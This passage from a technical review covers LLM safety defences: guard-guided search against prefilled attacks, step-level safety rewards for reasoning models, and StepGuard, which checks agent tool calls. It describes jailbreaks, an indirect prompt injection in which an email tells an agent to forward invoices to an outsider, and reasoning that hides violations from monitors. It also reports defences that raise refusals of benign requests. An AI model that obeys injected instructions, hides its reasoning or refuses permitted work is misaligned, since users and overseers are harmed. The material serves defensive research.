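The results weaken Janiak and colleagues' guess that the SFT term held ORPO back. Nguyen and colleagues gave that term more relative influence by using a smaller weight on the preference term, and ORPO still had low miss rates on unfamiliar prompts. This evidence is limited, though, because so much else differed between the two studies.

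*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) offers some further support for ORPO, though it tested something different: how much the defences of safety-trained models weaken after fine-tuning on harmless tasks. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on school mathematics, its average miss rate was 6.8% with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT and 9.1% with DPO. In engineering, law and cybersecurity, the rates for all six objectives fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, too close to tell apart.

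ORPO's lower miss rate in mathematics came with fewer solved problems. With the largest training budget, it had a miss rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, while another objective had a miss rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. Vennemeyer and colleagues' formula for ORPO compares log-probabilities instead of odds, so they may have tested a slightly different method.

To find out whether ORPO is weaker than other preference methods, someone would need to train models with DPO and KTO on the same 11,179 pairs and run all the models on both sets of tests with the same judge.

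## Scoring partial answers during generation: SAFFRON-1

Best-of-N scores only finished answers. A system can also score partial answers during generation and keep only the continuations that look safest. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SAFFRON-1* as a defence against prefilled openings.

### How the search works

SAFFRON-1 scores partial answers with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small version of Meta's guard model. This is an off-the-shelf guard run on unfinished answers, though the paper calls it a process reward model. A developer who already has a guard can therefore use it as a step scorer, though it may score fragments less reliably than whole answers.

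The guard directs a beam search, which develops several partial answers, or beams, side by side. Suppose the system keeps four beams and considers four possible next tokens for each:

1. The generator reads the four partial answers and calculates which tokens are likely to come next.
2. The system adds each of the four candidate tokens to each beam, which makes 16 extended answers.
3. The guard scores all 16.
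4. The system keeps the four with the highest scores, drops the other 12 and starts again from step 1.

For a 32-token answer, the guard runs 16 × 32 = 512 times. Best-of-4 runs it four times, once per finished answer, although the generator does about the same work in both cases.

In return, the search can find answers that best-of-N would almost never produce. Suppose a refusal requires the generator to choose a token with a 10% probability at each of three points. It would write that refusal about once in 1,000 attempts, so best-of-4 would include it about 0.4% of the time. A beam search could find it every time, as long as it considers those tokens and the guard scores them highly enough at each point.

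### Search did worse than best-of-N

Qiu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the first ten tokens of a harmful answer and let it write up to 32 more. At about 90 TFLOP (trillion arithmetic operations) of compute, the miss rate was around 50% for best-of-N, 70% for beam search and 80% for Monte Carlo tree search, which can look a few tokens ahead before it commits to one.

Exploring more continuations reduced misses but used more compute:

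| Search | Setting | Compute | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2 candidates per beam | 122 TFLOP | 78.1% |
| Beam search | 4 candidates per beam | 320 TFLOP | 56.2% |
| Tree search | No lookahead | 81 TFLOP | 90.6% |
| Tree search | 2 steps of lookahead | 87 TFLOP | 87.5% |

Qiu and colleagues call this the exploration–efficiency dilemma. Every extra continuation needs another call to the guard, and they argue that the cost of those calls outweighs the gain in safety. Their measure of efficiency is

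efficiency = log(compute ceiling / compute used) / miss rate.

The effect of adding candidates on the efficiency of beam search depends on the compute ceiling, which is an arbitrary choice. With a ceiling of 500 TFLOP, going from two candidates to four lowers efficiency from 1.80 to 0.80. At 5,000 TFLOP, it would raise efficiency slightly, from 4.75 to 4.89.

The sample was also small. The four miss rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests these runs used 32 prompts. If so, lookahead helped the tree search on only one prompt.

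Scoring can't account for all the extra compute either. Doubling the candidates doubles the calls to the guard, so compute should at most double if the number of beams and the length of the answers stay the same. It rose by a factor of 2.6, so something else must have changed.

### Too many calls, or poor scores?

The number of calls is a poor guide to the compute used, because some calls need much more than others. If a language model caches its intermediate results for text it has already processed, it only has to process the new token. The next table continues the example of four beams, with a prompt of 100 tokens.

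| | Best-of-4 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the guard | 4 | 512 |
| Tokens the guard reads, no caching | 528 | 59,648 |
| Tokens the guard reads, shared cache | 228 | 612 |

A model with 1 billion parameters needs roughly an eighth as much compute per token as one with 8 billion. Including the generator's compute, beam search would use about 26 times as much compute as best-of-4 without caching in the guard, but only about a fifth more with it. Qiu and colleagues say they gave best-of-N their shared cache in one comparison, but they don't say the same of beam search or tree search. Some of the compute they attribute to the number of calls may therefore come from reprocessing the same text.

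The SAFFRON-1 paper also suggests that search works better in mathematics because a system can take a majority vote among the final answers, while a safety question has no single right answer to vote on. That can't explain why best-of-N outperformed search here, since best-of-N didn't use voting either.

Another possible cause is that the scores are unreliable early in an answer. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models built for whole answers would score the opening of the better of two dialogue answers higher. The models did so 57% of the time after five tokens and 60% after 50, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a good answer and a bad one can begin in much the same way.

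Xie and colleagues then trained a reward model on fragments. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this raised the win-or-tie rate against ordinary answers from 68.0% to 74.3% when the search advanced one chunk of text at a time. The rate rose only from 61.7% to 62.3% when the search advanced one token at a time, as Qiu and colleagues' search does.

Search doesn't always beat best-of-N in mathematics either. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the two on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy and the best beam search 71.9%. The difference wasn't significant, but beam search used more compute. The scorer was also less reliable earlier in a solution. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with correctness near the end, but about 0.37 ten steps before that. This affects best-of-N less because it can rank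 finished solutions by their final scores.

If poor scores are part of the problem, using them more cautiously should help even if scoring takes as much computation as before. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the search from relying too heavily on the scorer. In one test with 64 candidates, ordinary step-guided search solved 66.4% of problems, best-of-N solved 65.8%, and search with the penalty solved 70.2%. With 16 candidates, the penalty added 0.27% to the running time.

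*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), however, found that as the generation budget grew, tree search did best, followed by beam search and then best-of-N. Search can evidently help when the scorer and task are suitable. For safety, both explanations are plausible, and Qiu and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between them. That would require comparing the methods at equal numbers of generated tokens, excluding the compute used for scoring.

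### One call for every possible next token

SAFFRON-1 reduces the number of scoring calls by using a scorer that Qiu and colleagues named a multifurcation reward model. An ordinary scorer takes a partial answer with one candidate token added and returns one number. The new scorer takes only the partial answer and returns a number for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting the score the guard would give if that token came next. Generating 32 tokens with four beams then takes 128 calls instead of 512, and considering more candidates adds no calls.

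The candidates are the generator's most likely next tokens, taken in order until they cover about 80% of the probability. This keeps the text fluent, but it also excludes refusal words that the generator gives a very low probability.

The scorer is itself a fine-tuned copy of Llama Guard 3 1B. To train it, Qiu and colleagues ran the original guard on every opening of the conversations in HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, and recorded the scores. The result is Safety4M, a set of 4 million token-level scores that needed no new human labels. For a partial answer *s* followed by token *a*, the loss is

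loss = (*M*(*s*)ₐ − *R*(*s*, *a*))²

where *M*(*s*)ₐ is the new scorer's prediction for *a* and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the guard's score. The training compares only the token that actually came next in the conversation, since scoring every alternative would need a separate call to the guard for each one. At best, the new scorer learns to reproduce the guard's judgements, including its mistakes.

Most of SAFFRON-1's predictions were within 1 point of the guard's score, on a scale that ran from about −10 to +10. Errors of that size matter little when one continuation is clearly worse than another, but they could change the order of continuations with similar scores.

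Some tokens never appear in the training conversations, and Qiu and colleagues give non-English tokens as an example. Training doesn't directly correct the scores of these tokens, so one of them could have a high score for no good reason. SAFFRON-1 sets their scores to minus infinity so that the search can't choose them. A service that answers in Arabic or Hindi would therefore probably need a scorer trained on conversations in those languages, or the ban could block ordinary words.

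The last change is a cache shared between beams. If four 32-token answers have the same first 20 tokens, the system stores those 20 once and each answer's remaining 12 separately, for 68 tokens instead of 128. Best-of-N benefits less because its answers share little beyond the prompt.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* proposes a similar scorer that also scores all possible next tokens at once, but uses it to steer a model towards human preferences in general, not just safety. It trains the scorer on comparisons with a Bradley–Terry loss.

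### Fewer misses, but still many

For the main comparison, Qiu and colleagues gave every method the same average compute as best-of-32. They tested the methods on HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' work on shallow refusals, and on 200 prompts from the Ai2 Refusals benchmark.

| Method | Miss rate, HEx-PHI | Miss rate, Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
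| Tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

SAFFRON-1 is also a beam search, so its lead over best-of-N supports the view that the compute required had limited beam search. Qiu and colleagues didn't test the new scorer, the ban on unseen tokens and the shared cache separately, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

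Adding beams reduced the miss rate on HEx-PHI further, from 82.7% with one beam to 66.7% with four, 49.7% with 16 and 33.6% with 64. With one beam, the system chose the candidate with the best safety score at every step, yet this lowered the miss rate by only seven points. Either the candidates rarely included one that led away from the harmful answer, or the scorer often failed to give it the best score.

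Even with 64 beams, a third of the attacks succeeded. Each doubling of the number of beams lowered the attack success rate by about eight percentage points on average, so reaching 5% would take around 700 beams if that trend continued.

Training the generator may be a better defence against this attack. On another version of Llama-3-8B, Zhao and colleagues removed most of these misses with SFT on recovery examples, which adds no compute when the model answers. The prompts and judges differed, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Qiu and colleagues looked at a model trained on recovery examples, but they compared only its wording and didn't report its miss rate. They found its refusals repetitive, with 77% beginning "I cannot fulfill your request", but a repetitive refusal still blocks the output.

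A developer could also combine the search with a generator trained on recovery examples, which would produce more refusals for the search to find. SAFFRON-1 always returns one of its beams, even when all of them look unsafe. Adding a minimum score would let the system withhold an answer in that case.

### What the tests leave open

Qiu and colleagues don't name the model that judged whether an answer was a violation. They note that researchers typically use a separate model as the judge, but the only safety model in their experimental setup is Llama Guard 3 1B. If the guard was also the judge, SAFFRON-1 was optimising almost directly for the measure used to evaluate it. The true miss rates could then be higher than reported, and its lead over best-of-N could partly reflect higher guard scores rather than safer answers. Scoring the same answers with an independent judge would settle whether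 that happened.

The SAFFRON-1 paper also doesn't report how often the method refuses benign requests. Since the search chooses only from likely tokens, it probably wouldn't turn many ordinary answers into refusals. But it ranks candidates by safety alone, which could make harmless answers vaguer or less accurate. The published examples contain some odd text. In one refusal the model calls itself a "human rights advocate", and in another a "professional ethics enthusiast".

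All the results come from one 8-billion-parameter generator, one type of attack and answers of at most 32 new tokens, which is a sentence or two. The tests therefore don't cover answers that open harmlessly and become dangerous several paragraphs later. The scorer also depends on the generator's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so a model with a different tokenizer needs its own scorer. The defence works only if the developer controls how the model runs, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the search.

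### Cheaper step scores in 2026

Several later projects score text as the generator writes it, but they report mostly on checking one answer at a time. Some classifiers in production also work this way.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model with 0.8 billion parameters. Its predecessor generated its verdict as text, which would take a lot of compute to repeat at every token. The new version attaches a small scoring layer to the model's internal state, so a single pass through an answer gives a verdict on the partial answer at each token.

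*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a probe that replaces the separate guard model. The probe is a small network that reads the internal states the generator has already computed, and it adds less than 0.5% overhead to running the model. It can also help choose what the generator writes next, which brings it closer to SAFFRON-1. Each probe has to fit the internal states of a particular generator, so Ant Group released versions for 29 open models.

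Training a probe like this raises a problem with labels. Most safety datasets have one label for the whole answer, and applying "unsafe" to every token would teach the probe to flag the harmless beginning as well. SingProbe instead gives more weight to the tokens that the probe currently considers risky:

weight of token *t* ∝ exp(β*p*ₜ/*T*)

Here *p*ₜ is the predicted risk, *T* controls how sharply the weights differ, and β runs from 0 to 1. Early in training the predictions are all similar, so β is near 0 and every token counts equally. As the predictions spread out, β rises. For example, with β = 1, *T* = 0.2 and predicted risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the third token receives about 95% of the weight. This concentrates training on the part of an unsafe answer that is probably harmful, and on the false alarms in a safe one.

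*SentGuard* (2026) addresses the same problem at the sentence level. It trains a guard on whole conversations, then on answers cut off after each sentence, so the guard learns when the harm begins. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* checks a model's partial reasoning against a minimum safety score and doesn't try to raise the score above that minimum, which should leave harmless reasoning mostly unchanged.

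*SafeSpec* (2026) adds safety checks to speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a smaller one draft text for it to verify. On harmless tasks, Qwen3-32B ran 2.06 times as fast as normal with the safety checks and 2.14 times as fast with a similar method that lacks them. With SafeSpec, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 96%, compared with 98% for the undefended model.

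## Step scores for the reasoning behind an answer: STAIR and ARMOR

SAFFRON-1 scores parts of the answer. A reasoning model also writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the request before answering, and that text can break a policy even when the answer doesn't. For example, a model asked for the scam message in the earlier example might draft it in full in its chain of thought and then refuse. A guard that checked only the answer would miss that draft.

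*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. The model's safety scores were much lower when the scorer evaluated both the reasoning and the answer than when it evaluated only the answer. Some of this gap may come from the scorer, a small reward model, which could rate a long discussion of a harmful request as unsafe even if it contains nothing usable.

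Policy-violating material in a model's reasoning matters most if users can read it, but bad reasoning can lead to a bad answer even when it is hidden. In an example from *Don't Command, Cultivate* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1 received a request for a graphic description of a man being flayed. It checked its policy, concluded that the policy allowed graphic violence, and wrote the scene. The system cut the answer off only after much of it had appeared. A process reward model might have flagged the mistaken step before the answer began.

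### How STAIR labels steps

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, first to reason about safety and then to prefer reasoning steps that lead to safe answers.

Training starts with SFT on just under 20,000 examples, about half from PKU-SafeRLHF and half from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. GPT-4o wrote each example as a series of titled steps followed by a final answer, much like the written safety reasoning that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

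The model then generates its own preference data through Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch is a reasoning step:

1. The system follows the tree from the prompt to a step that it has not yet extended.
2. The model writes four possible next steps.
3. The system picks one, and the model continues from it to a final answer.
4. The model rates that answer for helpfulness and safety, which gives a reward.
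5. The system uses the reward to update the value of every step that led to the answer.

It repeats this up to 200 times per prompt. To decide which branch to follow, it picks the step with the highest

value + 1.5 √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of visits to the step and *N* the number of visits to its parent. Suppose the parent has 60 visits. A step with a value of 1.2 and 40 visits gets 1.68, while one with a value of 0.5 and three visits gets 2.25. The search therefore tries the less explored step, even though it looks worse so far.

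The reward is *R* = *SH* + 2*S*, where *H* is helpfulness, from −1 to 1, and *S* is 1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one. For the scam request, it might work out like this:

| Answer | *H* | *S* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with useful advice on spotting scams | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Curt refusal | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Useless scam message | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Convincing scam message | 1 | −1 | −3 |

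Every safe answer beats every unsafe one. Greater helpfulness raises the reward for a safe answer but lowers it for an unsafe one.

Two steps that follow the same earlier steps become a preference pair if their values differ enough and the better one's value is high enough. The DPO loss is the same as before, except that *d*⁺ and *d*⁻ are now changes in the log-probability of a single step. Zhang and colleagues add a small SFT term to preserve the reasoning format, and this term may also help keep the preferred steps from losing probability.

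STAIR repeats the search and training three times, using 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 helpfulness prompts in each round. It also uses jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals, with 1,000 in the second round and 2,000 in the third.

The search trees also provide 70,000 pairs for training a process reward model, which guides search at run time. This model learns from comparisons with a Bradley–Terry loss, so a threshold on its scores would need calibrating, as it would for a critic.

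### Most of STAIR's gain came from training

The table gives results for Llama. The safety score is one minus GPT-4o's harmfulness rating on StrongREJECT, averaged over two kinds of jailbreak. A harmful answer that is only partly useful gets partial credit, so the score is not a miss rate. The win rate is against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions.

| Version | Safety score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
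| Original model | 0.41 | 25.6% |
| Original model, prompted to reason | 0.38 | 22.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.47 | 9.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.51 | 15.3% |
| STAIR, SFT only | 0.65 | 31.2% |
| STAIR, one round of step-level DPO | 0.70 | 34.5% |
| STAIR, two rounds | 0.80 | 36.2% |
| STAIR, three rounds | 0.88 | 38.7% |
| STAIR, three rounds and beam search | 0.94 | over 3 points higher |

Training raised the safety score by 0.47, and search added another 0.06, which halved the remaining gap to a perfect score. Prompting the original model to reason did not help, so the improvement depended on training it to reason about safety.

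Best-of-N and beam search each added about 0.06, so scoring partial reasoning had no clear advantage over ranking finished answers. However, searching by whole steps needs far fewer scoring calls than searching token by token, as SAFFRON-1 does.

Splitting the training data into steps also made only a modest difference. With equal numbers of examples from the same search trees, DPO on complete responses gave a safety score of 0.67 and DPO on steps gave 0.70. Generating fresh data after each round mattered more. Zhang and colleagues got a score of 0.73 when they used all the prompts in a single round and 0.88 after three rounds.

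STAIR's own tests used only the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so they don't show how often it refuses harmless ones. In *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful*, Mou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that STAIR cut Llama's miss rate on WildJailbreak from 18.3% to 2.0% but raised its benign refusal rate on XSTest from 6.3% to 23.9%. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples did worse on both, with a 3.9% miss rate and a 40.7% benign refusal rate.

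Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the Qwen version of STAIR in *ARMOR*. Its benign refusal rate rose from 14.0% after SFT to 28.4% after the three preference rounds, so the rounds that reduced misses also doubled mistaken refusals. This team and the separate team that developed DOOR were both comparing STAIR with their own methods, but they found much the same problem.

### ARMOR scores each judgement separately

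ARMOR treats a jailbreak as a plain harmful request in disguise. In one example, a user asks for a report by a security researcher, with a long introduction about the researcher's career and employer, and wants it to include code for a known Linux vulnerability. ARMOR reasons in three steps before it answers:

- **Strategy:** the prompt hides a harmful request inside a larger task.
- **Intent:** the user wants code that exploits the vulnerability.
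- **Safety:** the policy prohibits providing such code.

ARMOR's prompt includes the policy and a library of 29 jailbreak strategies. The strategy and intent behind a training example are often known, because the researchers had a language model disguise harmful requests using a chosen strategy. For existing jailbreaks, another model identified both.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50,000 examples: 15,000 harmful prompts, 10,000 benign ones and 25,000 from UltraFeedback. They then sampled four candidates for each step, and GPT-4o rated each from 1 to 5 against the known answer. They continued sampling from the best and worst candidates, so the data included recoveries from bad steps as well as reasoning that was good throughout.

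They rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and paired steps scoring above 0.5 with steps scoring at least 0.8 lower. If the rescaling was linear, they paired steps rated 5 with steps rated 3 or lower. This produced 3,000 pairs for DPO and 7,000 scored examples for a process reward model.

STAIR scores a step by where it leads, so a poor step can score well if the model later recovers. ARMOR's labels can show that the model misunderstood the request even if it went on to refuse. ARMOR's labels take more preparation because someone has to supply the correct strategy, intent and safety judgement.

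The table compares ARMOR with STAIR's Qwen version. In the two adaptive attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and Adversarial Reasoning, a language model repeatedly revises a prompt to get past a particular target.

| Model | Misses, AutoDAN-Turbo | Misses, Adversarial Reasoning | Misses, WildJailbreak | Benign refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96% | 98% | 78.4% | 3.2% |
| STAIR, SFT only | 36% | 78% | 58.1% | 14.0% |
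| STAIR, three rounds | 28% | 52% | 33.1% | 28.4% |
| ARMOR | 4% | 8% | 0.3% | 14.0% |

Each adaptive attack used 50 harmful goals, so ARMOR failed on two and four of them, respectively. The WildJailbreak result overstates ARMOR's robustness because its training data included other WildJailbreak prompts and its library drew on strategies from the same source. STAIR also started from an older Qwen model. Its miss rate was 33.1% here, but Mou and colleagues measured 2.0% for the Llama version, so results can vary greatly with the model and the test setup.

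### What ARMOR gains from training and at run time

Zhao and colleagues also tested both models with and without the strategy library and policy in the prompt. These are the miss rates on WildJailbreak:

| Model | Without library and policy | With library and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.4% | 43.4% |
| ARMOR | 26.3% | 0.3% |

Training alone helped more than the added text alone, but only using both brought misses close to zero. ARMOR missed 8.4% without the library and 0.6% without the policy, so each made up for much of the loss of the other. Training a model without the strategy step raised misses to 5.2%.

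A developer can also update the library without retraining. A model trained without three of the strategies missed 2% to 4% of attacks that used them. Adding descriptions of those strategies to the prompt cut the miss rate to between 0% and 1%.

The gain from search is less clear. On a set of prompts chosen because they were hard for ARMOR, the SFT version answered safely 74% of the time, and search with 16 candidates reached 92%. But ARMOR's design applies search to the model after DPO, so part of this 18-point gain may come from preference training. As with STAIR, best-of-N and beam search reached the same level.

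When ARMOR identified the strategy correctly, it tended to judge intent and safety better, and when it got the intent right, it always answered safely. This may be partly because easy prompts are easy at every step, so the experiment without the strategy step is stronger evidence that the step helps.

ARMOR lost three percentage points on each of two mathematics tests. A variant, ARMOR-Think, cuts the safety reasoning to about a third of its length and, once it has judged a request safe, reasons freely about how to answer. ARMOR-Think scored above the original Qwen model on both tests. It had a 0.1% miss rate on WildJailbreak and refused 15.8% of benign requests.

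### Does a separate coherence score help?

*AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) scores each step for safety and for coherence, meaning whether it follows from earlier steps. Its examples involve everyday risks, such as an assistant suggesting that someone reply to a text while driving. The team trained a process reward model on about 12,000 reasoning paths of up to seven steps, which GPT-4o had labelled.

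The coherence score added little to safety detection. On a balanced test, the full model's F1 score for safety, which combines the share of unsafe steps it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, was 0.82, compared with 0.81 with the safety score alone. Adding the two scores together could also rank a coherent but dangerous answer above a safe but clumsy one. For example, an answer scoring 0.95 for coherence and 0.60 for safety would rank above one scoring 0.60 for coherence and 0.90 for safety.

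The model was least reliable in the middle of the reasoning. Its F1 score for safety was 0.94 on the first step and 0.93 on the last, but only about 0.73 to 0.76 on steps two to four. A system that blocks at the first low-scoring step would make more mistakes on those middle steps. AURA averages scores over steps, which could hide a dangerous step among safe ones.

### SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning models

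STAIR and ARMOR start with models that do not normally write long reasoning. Jia and colleagues instead compared ways of making existing reasoning models safer: three SFT datasets (STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1), a preference method called contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), and reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts.

The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, then Qwen3-8B. Higher scores are better throughout. AIR-Bench measures refusals of harmful requests, and AIME 2024 is a set of competition math problems.

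| Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.26 / 0.40 | 46.3% / 74.2% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.51 | 46.9% / 74.7% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 / 0.49 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 42.6% / 67.6% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.41 / 0.43 | 39.6% / 60.1% |
| CPO | 0.59 / 0.79 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 41.7% / 68.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 49.5% / 75.2% |

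SFT's effect depended heavily on the data. SafeChain made Qwen3 less safe and worse at mathematics, while STAR-1 made both models safer with little change in their AIME scores. But STAR-1 barely helped IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, raising its AttaQ score by 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek model. Jia and colleagues suggest that the STAR-1 answers suited the smaller DeepSeek model's style because DeepSeek-R1 generated them.

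Reinforcement learning had the best safety scores, but it beat SFT with the STAR-1 dataset by only 0.02 to 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench. The choice of SFT dataset made a larger difference. None of the tests measured refusals of benign requests, so some of the improvement could come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

The paper's explanation of why SFT weakens reasoning is also doubtful. After SFT on STAR-1, the DeepSeek model's next-token predictions on AIME problems were more certain at words such as "wait", where a model may change course. Jia and colleagues argue that this stops the model from exploring other solutions, but the fine-tuned model solved slightly more of those problems than the original.

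### The objection to rewarding reasoning

The reward model in that experiment took both the reasoning and the answer as input. Critics object that rewarding reasoning for looking safe can make it a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer. A model can earn a higher score by reasoning more safely or by leaving out the parts that a grader would penalise.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers that violate policy, and its reasoning reveals 900 of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning would catch those 900 at best and miss the other 100. Suppose training then cuts the violations to 400, but the reasoning reveals only 100 of them. The monitor would now miss 300, so more violations would get through even though the model produced fewer.

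OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was not to show automated graders the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good, but training on the answer can still change the reasoning that leads to it.

The objection applies with different force to each method:

- STAIR's grader sees only the final answer, so it never rewards a step for how it reads. DPO still trains the model to write the steps that led to high-scoring answers.
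- ARMOR's grader reads every step but compares it with a known answer, which makes empty reassurance harder to reward. The model could still learn to write the expected analysis without relying on it.
- Mou and colleagues rank reasoning paths by how early the model stops to reflect on safety, often with a word such as "wait". This comes closest to rewarding a visible feature of the text.

Jia and colleagues argue for training on the reasoning because controlling only the answer is not enough if unsafe material first appears in the reasoning. This argument is strong when users can see the reasoning. When they can't, as Zhao and colleagues assume for ARMOR, a developer could instead use a process reward model only at run time, to choose among candidates. This would still favour reasoning that looks safe, but it would not train the generator to produce more of it.

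None of these experiments settles whether the reasoning was still a reliable record after training. One test would be to give a monitor the reasoning from before and after training, without the answers, and compare how well the monitor predicts which answers break the policy.

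## Blocking an agent's tool calls one at a time: StepGuard

STAIR and ARMOR judge text, which does little harm until someone reads or uses it. An agent can break a policy by acting, such as by sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment. A guard that reads the record of a finished task can report that the agent leaked a document, but it can't undo the leak. *StepSafe* (2026), which describes a guard for agents, also says that preventing harm means identifying the risk before the action takes effect.

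Harmful actions can also be harder to recognise than harmful answers, because the user's request may be innocent and the tool call may look ordinary. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a system for checking tool calls against formal rules, notes that whether a call is allowed can depend on earlier actions, what the user has seen and whether the agent has already tried the same operation. For example, a second refund might violate policy even if the first was correct.

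### One email task, checked call by call

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice and forward it to a colleague, but the supplier's email tells the agent to send all of last year's invoices to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Before each tool call runs, the guard reads the user's request, the list of tools, the earlier calls and their results, and the proposed call.

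| Proposed call | What the guard should notice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the inbox for the supplier | The user asked for this | Safe |
| 2. Open the latest email | The task requires it | Safe |
| 3. Forward the invoice to Dana | The user named Dana | Safe |
| 4. Forward last year's invoices to the outside address | The instruction came from the email, not the user | Unsafe |

Calls 3 and 4 use the same tool, so the guard can't use the tool's name to decide which one to block. It can't use the presence of an attack either, because the hidden instruction is already in the history when the agent proposes call 3.

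General-purpose models often flag safe calls. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as a guard on calls from AgentDojo, a simulated environment with tasks such as banking and email. It flagged all 352 unsafe calls, but its overall accuracy was only 55.7%, so it must also have flagged about 62% of the 868 safe ones.

### Safe and unsafe branches from the same history

Zheng and colleagues built StepGuard, a guard model with 4 billion parameters, to make this distinction. Real unsafe runs are too rare to supply enough training data, so they wrote a program called StepGen to generate them:

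1. StepGen picks a source of risk, a type of failure, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. A language model then plans a task in which one particular action is the first unsafe one.
2. StepGen simulates the whole task, including the tools' replies, with the agent taking the unsafe action.
3. It returns to the point just before that action and generates two safe continuations. In one, the agent declines. In the other, it recognises the risk and continues the task in a safe way.
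4. It generates a separate, harmless task that uses the same set of tools.

In the email task, the unsafe branch would contain call 4. In one safe branch, the agent would refuse to send the old invoices, and in the other, it would ignore the hidden instruction and tell the user that Dana has the invoice. All three branches share calls 1 to 3 and the supplier's email, so a guard that treated the email as proof of a violation would misclassify both safe branches as unsafe.

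The guard could still rely on the tool's name despite the shared history, because the unsafe branch may be the only one that forwards anything after the split. The separate harmless task addresses this by including a legitimate use of the same tool, such as forwarding a year of invoices to an outside accountant at the user's request. For 15 especially sensitive tools, including payment services and the command line, StepGen also pairs each unsafe call with an authorised call to the same tool.

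Zheng and colleagues tested both parts of the data with SFT on equal numbers of examples, and both helped. Adding the harmless tasks raised the F1 score on a test of malicious requests from 69.2 to 75.2. Labelling intermediate steps raised average accuracy on completed runs from 80.4% to 83.8%.

The data could still contain systematic mistakes, because the same language model labelled the steps and audited the results. But the audit was strict, and only 1,630 of the 5,250 groups of runs in one batch passed all the checks. StepGuard also correctly judged 82 of 100 runs from another source that people had labelled by hand. It missed six of the 50 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe ones.

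### SFT first, then reinforcement learning

Zheng and colleagues trained the first version of StepGuard with SFT on verdicts and explanations written by GPT-5.4. They first discarded examples whose verdicts didn't match StepGen's labels.

The guard blocked too much, wrongly flagging 30.7% of safe cases. It also missed 8.9% of unsafe ones. Unlike the Arabic-capable models that collapsed after training on refusals alone, this guard overblocked despite training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

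Zheng and colleagues continued training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same input. The guard writes eight verdicts on each case. A verdict earns 1 if both the safety label and the type of risk are right, 0.5 if only the safety label is right, and 0 if the safety label is wrong. Its advantage is

*A* = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

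Training makes verdicts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Zheng and colleagues' version, Balance-GRPO, multiplies each advantage by two weights. One gives more influence to whichever class, safe or unsafe, has fewer examples in the batch. The other gives more influence to whichever class the guard currently judges less accurately:

weight of the weaker class = 1 + 2 × (accuracy gap between the classes).

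Suppose the guard is right on 70% of safe cases and 90% of unsafe ones. If the target is equal accuracy, safe cases get a weight of 1.4 and unsafe cases keep a weight of 1. The weight on safe cases shrinks as the gap closes, and the method ignores gaps below about two percentage points.

The table converts the published accuracies into error rates.

| Training | Safe cases flagged | Unsafe cases missed | Accuracy gap, in points | Overall accuracy |
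|---|---|---|---|---|
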